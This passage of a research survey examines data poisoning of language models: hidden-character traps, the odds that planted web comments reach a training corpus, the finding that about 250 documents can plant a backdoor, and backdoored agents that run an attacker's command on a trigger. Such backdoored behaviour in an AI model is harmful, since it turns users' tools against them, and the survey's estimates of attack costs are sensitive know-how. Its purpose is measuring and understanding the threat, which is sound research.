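Training went through the books twice, so a trap with 1,000 repetitions occurred 2,000 times. Even then, a 25-token trap was barely detectable. Less predictable traps were easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to 0.8 for the least predictable.

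The gap between 90 occurrences and 1,000 partly reflects differences between the models. BLOOM trained on about two tokens per parameter and CroissantLLM on about 2,300, so CroissantLLM had far less capacity to store any one string. Developers now often train small models on trillions of tokens, and CroissantLLM is the better guide to those models. BLOOM may be more comparable to the largest models, although it trained on much less text than its successors.

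The traps would probably survive much of the usual processing. Meeus and colleagues put one in an invisible HTML element and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawler software behind Common Crawl, retrieved it. They found that common rule-based filters and filters that reject improbable text didn't remove the traps. Deduplication of whole documents wouldn't remove them either, but a tool that removes repeated passages would. A follow-up, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), replaced the identical copies with slightly different ones, which exact matching would miss. Exact matching of long passages should miss invisible marks between different words for the same reason.

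### From marks to poison

An owner's mark and an attacker's poison must both survive the website, the extractor, the filters and the tokeniser, and both must occur often enough for the model to learn them. A pipeline that preserves marks therefore probably also preserves poison written in the same characters, and the number of repetitions needed for a mark gives a rough idea of how many an attacker would need.

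The similarity is closest in the fine-tuning experiment, where the mark is in effect a backdoor with the cue as its trigger and a harmless reply. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) had already used lookalike letters as a backdoor trigger, relying on the unusual tokens they produce. If nobody cleaned the text first, someone who could get a few dozen documents into a company's fine-tuning data might therefore be able to teach its model an invisible trigger.

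It is harder to draw conclusions about poison from the pretraining studies, because an auditor needs much less than an attacker does. An auditor can use a slightly lower loss to prove that a model trained on a document, even if the document changed nothing the model writes. An AUC of 0.748 is useful to an owner with many marked texts, but it doesn't mean that the model would ever produce the trap. Neither study tried to change a model's behaviour, and Meeus and colleagues distinguish their traps from backdoors on these grounds.

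An attacker also has to get the invisible or lookalike trigger into the input when someone uses the model. Ordinary users don't type tag characters or put Cyrillic letters in English words, so the attacker would have to write the input or hide the trigger in a document the model will read.

Lookalikes and invisible characters are even less suited to spreading a false claim. If someone plants thousands of sentences about Boeing but spells the name with a Cyrillic о, the model mostly learns to associate the claim with a rare string of tokens rather than the company's usual name. The altered spelling might get the claim past a filter that searches for the name, but it would probably weaken the claim's effect on answers to ordinary questions. Plain text hidden by a stylesheet avoids this drawback because it can keep the usual spelling.

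Finding such characters in a corpus doesn't reveal who put them there or why. They may come from a Persian article, a damaged file or an emoji, or from an author who wants to detect or discourage AI training. *ExpShield* (2024), for example, proposes that owners add text that readers can't see, including zero-width characters, to protect their pages from language models. As more owners do this, a larger share of the unusual characters in web text will be deliberate but not malicious, and auditors will find attacks harder to identify.

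## How much planted text passes the filters into a training corpus?

Most planted text never reaches the training corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate that about one in 750 attempts to plant a comment on a randomly chosen web page would succeed in getting it into the final corpus. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. Of the comments that do get onto a page, about one in 25 would reach the corpus.

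### Changing a dataset after its makers have looked at it

Earlier research studied sources that an attacker already knew a dataset would include. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60.

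In "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical," Carlini et al. bought a few expired domains that had hosted images for each of ten datasets. They served no images from these domains, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 percent of the total), which made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60 percent of trials. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none.

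Their second method used Wikipedia, which many developers download as periodic snapshots. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an outsider could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. A false edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the live page soon after. Carlini and colleagues used the typical speed of such corrections to estimate that an attacker could get edits into the snapshots of 6.5 percent of English articles and a median of 8.2 percent across other languages. These figures don't account for bans and limits on rapid editing, which would stop most attempts on that scale.

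Dataset makers have partly fixed the first problem. Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes with any change to the file. The most popular download tool can check these hashes, but the check also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the researchers' first warning had no hashes.

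The Wikipedia problem is harder to assess. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness and has since changed how it makes snapshots. Its *Wikimedia Downloads* page describes the old text snapshots as deprecated. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* explains that the new ones come from a stored table of page histories, and the foundation dropped the mid-month snapshot in January 2026. The new system probably makes the old timing predictions useless. However, none of these pages mentions poisoning, and a monthly snapshot could still include a false edit that nobody has corrected.

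Neither repair would protect a corpus built from Common Crawl because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the open web has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor who checks changes. They didn't follow planted text through extraction and filtering, which could remove it before training.

### Estimating the chance of inclusion

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate the inclusion probability of planted text. It multiplies three probabilities:

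P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

Whether planted text reaches the corpus depends on three probabilities. The first is the chance that an outsider can put text on a page. The second is the chance that the extractor includes that text in its output. The third is the chance that the extracted document passes the filters. The second and third are conditional on the text having passed the previous stage.

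They applied the method to public comments, using the pipeline for Dolma 3. To estimate the first probability, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system. They then replaced the comments on archived pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through resiliparse and the filters. The last column below applies their percentages to a million randomly chosen pages.

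| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5 percent of the captured comments, and the inclusion probability over the whole chain is about 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent without explaining the difference, which hardly affects the result.

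Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 poisoned documents, which earlier experiments found to be enough to plant a backdoor. Reaching it would take

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

That is a lot of pages for a person, but not for a program that posts automatically. The figure also overstates the work, because an attacker can skip pages that plainly have no comments. A comment successfully placed on a crawled page has a probability of 0.719 × 0.055, or nearly 4 percent, of being included, so about 6,300 such comments would be enough.

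The 3.4 percent probably overstates the share of pages where a stranger can post. It counts pages that show signs of comments, and some of those may be closed to new comments or require an account. In the study's breakdown by platform, at most 23 percent of pages with comments had forms that were open without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the chance for a random page would fall to about 0.03 percent. The 23 percent is only a rough guide, because the breakdown lists more pages with comments than the main scan had pages in total and so must come from a different sample. The figure of 6,300 wouldn't change, since it counts only comments that were placed.

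Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13 percent with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, and conclude that comments could affect more data. The comparison is misleading because 0.13 percent is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067 percent is a share of the finished corpus. To reach 0.13 percent of a typical crawl of three billion pages, an attacker would also have to comment on every page that has comments, about 100 million in all.

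### Why filters miss a small addition

The filters score whole documents, so a planted sentence passes or fails with the page around it. Suppose someone adds 40 words averaging seven letters to a 1,000-word article whose words average five. The document's average rises from 5 to 5.08. A rule loose enough to accept ordinary articles won't reject the page for that, and the same is true of rules about symbols, repetition and total length.

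Even rules that check individual sentences may keep or remove the whole document. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models for which Dolma 3 was built, describes a rule that counts questionable sentences, such as those with many capitalised words. It removes a document if it has fewer than five sentences or if at least 20 percent of them are questionable. An article with 30 sentences, five of them questionable, could therefore stay in the corpus unchanged. C4 is a partial exception, because some of its rules delete individual lines and keep the rest of the page. Those rules would remove some lists of hidden keywords, but an ordinary sentence should pass.

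The 5.5 percent therefore mostly reflects how many web pages the filters reject for other reasons. According to *Olmo 3*, the general rules removed 76 percent of all documents in the pool and the English filter another 2.5 percent, before the quality classifier removed any. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2 percent of the pages passed. Pages with planted comments passed about a quarter less often, a difference the researchers don't consider significant.

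An experiment with rewording supports this explanation. Graf and colleagues had a language model write comments with false claims, told it which ones had survived the pipeline, and asked it to improve them over several rounds. Survival didn't rise significantly, as expected if the page determines the result more than the comment's wording does. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed on a page that scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

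Because the filters keep or discard whole pages, they will also discard an attacker's well-written false claim if its page is full of menus or written in Polish.

### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that automatically placed advertisements are almost useless for poisoning, although buying them is an easier way to put text on other people's pages than posting thousands of comments. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93 percent were empty placeholders, which a script fills only when a browser loads the page, and none contained a text advertisement. P(captured) was therefore zero, so the whole product is zero however many pages carry advertisements.

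Rendering the pages didn't help. The researchers loaded 10,000 of them in a browser, and most of the ad slots filled, but 76 percent contained an embedded page whose text the outer page couldn't read. Another 5.6 percent had text in the page itself. A manual check found that none of this text came from advertisers. Two-thirds was Google's list of suggested topics, and the rest was stray program code.

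The study left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner approves and adds to the page. That text often appears in the HTML as ordinary paragraphs, so this result doesn't apply to it.

### Text that site owners wrote for crawlers

Graf and colleagues simulated the planting, but text that site owners made for crawlers has also reached real archives. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had named as serving the output of tools such as Poison Fountain and the Nepenthes tarpit. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of those addresses between January and June 2026, including 495 from a Nepenthes maze and 14 from Poison Fountain.

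All three belonged to the developers of the tools. The archive had no such text from the other five addresses, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because a script produced the text. The only independent copy of Poison Fountain among them wasn't in Common Crawl. So there is good evidence that Common Crawl collects such text, but little evidence that it collects it from the ordinary site owners who install these tools.

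Zhang and colleagues also ran the tools' output through reconstructed versions of three public pipelines. Iocaine, in the table, is another tarpit.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poison Fountain's prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
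| Ordinary crawled pages in English (estimate) | 31% | 54% | 0.7% |

Poison Fountain's text passes the FineWeb and C4 filters at a higher rate than ordinary pages because these pipelines keep English text and only 28 percent of the ordinary pages were in English. The last row corrects for this by assuming that every ordinary page that survived was in English. Under that assumption, Poison Fountain's text survives less often than ordinary English pages under FineWeb and about equally often under C4.

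Most of the rejected text failed one rule about how many words must contain a letter. Real technical documentation failed that rule even more often, so the filters weren't responding to the errors in the planted text. This was clearer for code. About two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code that the researchers checked by hand had defects, yet 93.6 percent passed the filters for StarCoder2, compared with 95.0 percent of real code. StarCoder2's data comes from public code repositories, so the poisoned code would have to be uploaded to one first.

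Page layout greatly affected whether text passed the filters. When the researchers rebuilt the format of one home-made tarpit and varied it, changing a single minor formatting feature moved survival under FineWeb from 16 to 92 percent. Three sets of poisoned data from earlier published attacks also passed the pipelines at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean versions. All this text had to pass on its own, so a hidden sentence inside a genuine article should pass more easily.

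The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched the parts of the published FineWeb corpus that came from two 2025 crawls. Those crawls had stored 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze, and one of them was in FineWeb, with a time stamp that matched the archived copy to the second. The reconstructed pipeline passed 3.0 percent of archived maze pages, which predicts about one page in 36. One page is too few to confirm the rate precisely, but it shows that text made only for crawlers has passed a real pipeline.

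### When the owner of the site hides the text

The comments in the HalfLife study were visible to readers. Someone who hides text on their own site faces different odds at every stage.

| Stage | Public comments | Text hidden by the site's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler fetches the page | Taken as given | Uncertain, especially for a small site |
| Text can be placed | 3.4% | 100% on the owner's own pages |
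| Extractor keeps it | 71.9% | Nobody has measured it; depends on how the text is hidden |
| Page passes the filters | 5.5% | Nobody has measured it; depends on the owner's page |

HalfLife starts from pages that Common Crawl has already fetched, so it has no term for the first stage. This stage may matter most to an owner. Paris et al. (2026) note in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. *Data Scout* (2026), which describes a crawler for specialised subjects, checked 1,000 of the pages its crawler had found against Common Crawl. Common Crawl lacked 63 percent of them. In nearly all of those cases, the archive included the host and lacked only the particular page. So an owner whose site is in the archive can't assume that all of its pages are there.

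The second stage is no longer an obstacle, because a site owner needs nobody's permission to plant text. Hidden text is also more likely than a strange comment to remain until the crawler arrives. However, an owner can use only one site or a few, while a commenter can use thousands.

The chance that hidden text is extracted could be anywhere from almost zero to almost one, depending on the extractor and how the text is hidden. The 71.9 percent figure for comments is a poor guide to this chance because extractors often treat the comments under an article as clutter.

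Filters can't detect whether extracted text was hidden on the page, so the results for visible text are more useful at this last stage. A site's owner controls the rest of the page and can put the planted sentence in a good article, while a commenter has to find one. Copying that article across the site wouldn't help much, because deduplication would remove the copies. In the crawls that Zhang and colleagues examined, one home-made tarpit reused its pages under many addresses, and its 179 stored captures contained 55 distinct documents.

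For a rough estimate, suppose Common Crawl fetches 37 percent of a site's pages, as in the *Data Scout* sample, the extractor always keeps the hidden sentence, and the pages pass the filters as often as ordinary English ones. Under FineWeb's filters, each page would have a 0.37 × 0.31, or about 11 percent, chance of inclusion, so getting the sentence into 250 documents would take about 2,200 pages. Under DCLM's filters it would take about 95,000, though that figure is especially uncertain because only about four ordinary pages in the sample survived. A large publisher or shop has enough pages for either, but most site owners have fewer than 2,200.

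### Other pipelines and closed laboratories

The range from 2,200 to 95,000 pages also indicates how far the HalfLife result might shift with another developer's filters. Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3's pipeline and warn that other pipelines may give different probabilities. With differences this large, a single inclusion probability for "the web" wouldn't mean much.

Their simulation also assumed that a comment, once posted, stays up. To test posting, they installed WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data, on their own machines and allowed anonymous comments. Their automated comments went through. Real sites often have spam filters and moderators, which don't show up in an archived page, so the researchers accept that they may have overestimated the number of usable pages. A live test would have settled the question, but it would have involved spamming real websites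 and possibly poisoning real corpora.

Much less is known about the companies that build the most widely used models. They use their own crawlers as well as public archives, and they don't publish their filters. Their crawlers may reach pages that Common Crawl misses, which would raise the inclusion probability. Stricter filtering or a blocklist of known poisoning sites would lower it. Neither Graf and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues could test a commercial pipeline, so it isn't clear whether planted text is more or less likely to reach these companies' models than open ones.

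## How much poisoned text does it take to change a model?

About 250 poisoned documents can create a simple backdoor in a language model, and the number doesn't seem to rise for larger models trained on more text. Changing a model's answers about a familiar subject, such as which of two companies makes better aircraft, probably takes thousands of short passages, and later training may undo most of the change.

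In all of these experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data instead of planting it on a web page. The results still apply to hidden text, because after extraction it is no different from visible text.

Developers train a model further between pretraining and release, in steps called post-training. A model that hasn't had post-training is called a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations. In preference training, often with a method called DPO, they train it to favour the better of two answers. Some add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Poison in the pretraining data affects ordinary users only if its effects survive post-training.

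### Poison as a share of the training data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of whether pretraining poison survives post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to seven billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 0.1 percent of those tokens were poison, written as conversations between a user and an assistant. They then trained the models on clean data with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

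| Behaviour the poison was meant to teach | Trigger needed? | Did it survive post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100 percent of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Yes |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | Not measurably |
| Favouring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Yes |

After post-training, one of the seven-billion-parameter models still answered that Texas is smaller than California. The third attack failed to make models less safe, but they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

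The gibberish backdoor was the strongest of the four, so the researchers tested it again with less poisoned text. It worked about as well at 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent, and it clearly survived at 0.001 percent, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion.

If an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, the largest models would be hard to poison, because 0.1 percent of a ten-trillion-token corpus is ten billion tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues considered 0.1 percent practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of their data and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia. That argument is weaker now because Wikipedia makes up a much smaller part of newer corpora such as Dolma 3.

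Their experiments couldn't show whether the share of poisoned text or its total amount mattered. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a smaller share always meant fewer poisoned tokens.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by giving larger models more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each configuration three times,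 for 72 models in all.

A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that wrote normally until it met the trigger and then produced gibberish. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is calculated from the loss on a piece of text:

perplexity = e^loss.

Text with a perplexity of 200 is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 200 equally likely tokens. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

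The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens when it was trained on the standard amount of text, but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, or about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

Whether an attack requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the corpus matters more as the corpus grows. If it required the smallest model's share of 0.0035 percent, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 5,400 documents, and poisoning a model trained on ten trillion tokens would take more than 200,000. If the number is what matters, 250 might be enough for all of them. A larger corpus would then help the attacker, because developers would be collecting text from more places while the attacker would still need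 the same number of documents.

The most likely reason is that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so clean text doesn't train the model to continue it in a different way. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any forgetting caused by the extra clean text.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 percent. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Strings that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor, so a tester would be unlikely to find it by accident.

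They also found that packing many poisoned examples into one batch, the group of texts used for a single training step, made each example less effective. They suspect that a model needs to see poisoned text in a certain number of separate steps. Text planted on scattered web pages would be spread across steps without any effort from the attacker.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave similar results.

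### Where the figure of 250 may not apply

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated were roughly 50 tokens each, so 250 of them would contain only about 12,500. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments, and someone hiding a single sentence on each page would need even more pages.

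Neither study settles whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens matters. The failed attack with 100 documents used about 168,000 poisoned tokens. In the experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor was clear at one million tokens but not at 100,000. Both results fit a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens, but in both studies the number of documents changed along with the number of tokens.

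It is also uncertain whether the result holds for larger models and longer training. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while developers now often train even small models on trillions. Doubling the clean text for the two smallest models didn't weaken the attack. This is encouraging for an attacker, but doubling covers only a small part of that gap. Meeus and colleagues could barely detect short planted sequences in a small model trained on three trillion tokens, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating.

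The backdoors were also simple and fairly harmless. A model can easily learn to produce gibberish, because doing so doesn't require it to understand a situation or choose an action. Souly and colleagues list more complicated behaviours as an open question.

Finally, they didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survived post-training, and they accept that they haven't demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish. When they continued to pretrain Pythia on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Three ways of mixing in the poison all produced almost perfect backdoors, but the backdoors faded at different speeds. A backdoor that works when training ends may therefore not work in the product.

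### Changing a preference

Teaching a model to prefer Boeing to Airbus is a different task, because the rest of the corpus already contains plenty of text about both companies. Graf and colleagues tested this preference and two others, Citroën over Renault and Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. For each pair, the poison was 40 short questions and answers, repeated until they made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens.

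They then gave each model new texts in two versions that differed only in the company praised, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. A model with no preference would score around 50 percent. At 1.3 billion parameters, the clean base model scored 52.5 percent and the one trained with 0.001 percent poison scored 63.7 percent, a shift of 11.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations, the shift was 2.3 points.

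The researchers report their results by the poisoned share of the training data, but the base models' results depend more on the total amount of poisoned text. The token counts below are estimates based on 40 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in base model | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
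| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2,600,000 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2,800,000 | 17.6 | 2.7 |

The 65-million- and 709-million-parameter models shifted by similar amounts when they had seen similar numbers of poisoned tokens, even though those tokens made up ten times as large a share of the smaller model's training data. The 150-million-parameter model doesn't fit this pattern exactly, but the results suggest that the finding of Souly and colleagues may extend to preferences in base models, at least at these small sizes.

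An attacker who works through comments would have to place roughly 260,000 of them to get 520,000 tokens into the finished corpus. At about 50 tokens each, that many tokens is about 10,400 comments, and only about one placed comment in 25 reaches the corpus.

The attack was much weaker after fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift at the highest poison level, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. At 1.3 billion parameters, a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference after fine-tuning, with shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at the lowest, middle and highest poison levels. Each score is based on 20 test texts per pair of companies, so shifts this small could be noise.

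The wording of the poison also mattered. Plain prose without labels such as "User" and "Assistant" moved the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points at the highest poisoning level, nearly as much as the labelled version. Fine-tuning removed the effect, leaving the model 0.3 points below the clean one. Most web pages contain plain prose, and filters are least likely to detect poison written that way.

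A medical study found an effect at the same low share. Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their article in *Nature Medicine*. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that 0.001 percent misinformation increased harmful completions by 4.8 percent but left scores on standard language benchmarks unchanged. The review doesn't make clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. The researchers put the false text directly into the dataset, so they didn't test whether a web page could deliver it invisibly.

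### What survives post-training

Backdoors don't always survive post-training better than false beliefs do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that false beliefs survived it in models of up to seven billion parameters, while one of their backdoors did not.

A better explanation may be that post-training counters some of these behaviours more directly than others. Clean conversations don't contain the trigger for a gibberish backdoor, so they never correct it. Safety training, however, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which the failed backdoor was supposed to prevent. Fine-tuning also changes how a model answers questions in general, which could weaken a slight preference for one company. But a lack of direct correction can't fully explain why a backdoor persists, because the language-switching backdoor faded during clean pretraining that didn't contain its trigger.

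The two studies of preferences also used different post-training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used older public collections of conversations, while Graf and colleagues used part of the data for Olmo 3. More or better fine-tuning might remove more of the poison's effect, but neither group varied the fine-tuning to test this.

The strongest evidence that a backdoor survives later training is for a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs a program from an address the attacker controls. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb plus the poison, then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

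They compared poison made of sample conversations, in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the harmful command, with poison made of ordinary documents, such as guides and forum answers, that state the rule connecting the trigger to the command as a fact. They also compared a rare string as the trigger with an ordinary one, a company's name in a file path, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker putting it there.

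The figures below are for poison that made up 0.1 percent of the training data. Each is the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger and type of poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary file path, stated as a fact | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, stated as a fact | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

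Thirty-two attempts is a generous allowance. If an agent issues the command with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)³².

An agent that obeyed the trigger on 8 percent of attempts would score about 93 percent, so a score that high doesn't mean the agent nearly always obeys. An 8 percent rate is still alarming in a tool that many people use all day.

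Poison written as conversations was much less effective. With the four-billion model, it reached 3.2 percent for the file path and zero for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response, while a stated fact becomes knowledge the model can use in any format. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

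These results conflict with those of Graf and colleagues on whether the poison's effect lasts better with plain prose or conversations, and on whether larger models keep more or less of it. The difference in subject may explain part of this, since many pages in the corpus compare Boeing with Airbus, but no other text there discusses an invented rule about a file path. The variety of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 passages, while Hu and colleagues wrote about 10,000 topics in 50 styles.

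Their main result also required far more than 250 documents. They report that 0.0005 percent of the corpus was 2,500 documents, so 0.1 percent was about 500,000. With the rare string, the four-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts after training on 2,500 poisoned documents, but on only 0.8 percent after training on 50,000. Each figure comes from one training run, and the researchers attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to noise. An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive post-training and work reliably may therefore need many more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues reported.

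Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor hardly showed in the base models. It appeared during supervised fine-tuning, once the models had learned the format of a conversation. A developer who tested only the base model could easily miss it.

### Learning a response that no document contains

An auditor who searches a corpus for the behaviour that poison teaches may not find the poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither was in the training data.

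Their method depends on the gradient, the list of small adjustments that one training step would make to a model's parameters. The researchers first calculated the gradient for the secret itself, *g*ₛ. They then adjusted a separate piece of text until its gradient, *g*ₚ, pointed in nearly the same direction, which means making this quantity as large as possible:

(*g*ₚ · *g*ₛ) / (‖*g*ₚ‖ ‖*g*ₛ‖).

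Training on the second text changes a model in much the same way as training on the secret would. Less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens had to be poison, which is fewer than 500,000 of the ten billion tokens used to train the largest model.

To check whether a model had learned the secret, they looked for each token of the response among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a clean model would include any one of them with a probability of about 1 in 2,500, and all five tokens of a response with a probability of about

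(20 / 49,136)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷.

The researchers wanted to help owners prove that a developer had used their data, and the secrets were harmless random tokens. But they warn that someone could use the same method to plant a bias or a weakness.

For now, this attack would be hard to use on the open web. The attacker needs the same tokeniser as the target model and must train a similar model to prepare the text. The text is a jumble of words and fragments, and an ordinary quality classifier rejected every sample. It might pass more easily if hidden inside a long, well-written article, but that is a guess. Bouaziz and colleagues left post-training to future work.

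### What fine-tuning experiments can add

Pretraining is expensive, so some researchers study poisoning by fine-tuning a model that is already trained. In *PermaFrost-Attack*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) describe a threat very close to hidden web text, in which an attacker spreads small pieces of poison across many websites in the hope that Common Crawl will collect them. They called pretraining-scale experiments effectively infeasible, so instead of testing this attack they fine-tuned six existing models, with one to 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests but obey them when a trigger was present.

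Their results don't show a working backdoor. On average, the trigger turned refusal into obedience on about 20 percent of the test prompts and obedience into refusal on about another 20 percent. For three of the six models, the second change was more common. The percentages for five of the models are consistent with a test of only 33 prompts, and the models' responses were partly random, so many of the changes in both directions could be due to chance.

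Most of the paper concerns a possible way to detect backdoors by measuring how much a model's predictions change from one layer to the next. Kumar and colleagues found a characteristic dip when a model refused a request, but the dip appeared whether or not the trigger was present, so it seems to be a sign of refusal rather than poisoning.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more serious problem, which is that in some cases clean data was necessary for the poison to work. Researchers usually assume that clean data either dilutes poison or leaves it unaffected.

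Researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered Michael in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users by a copy without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German on 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that didn't. More training on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce this effect.

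In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with German. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. If *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, the strength of the backdoor is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀)).

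*q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for *a* and *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, *q* is zero and adding more of it does not change *L*.

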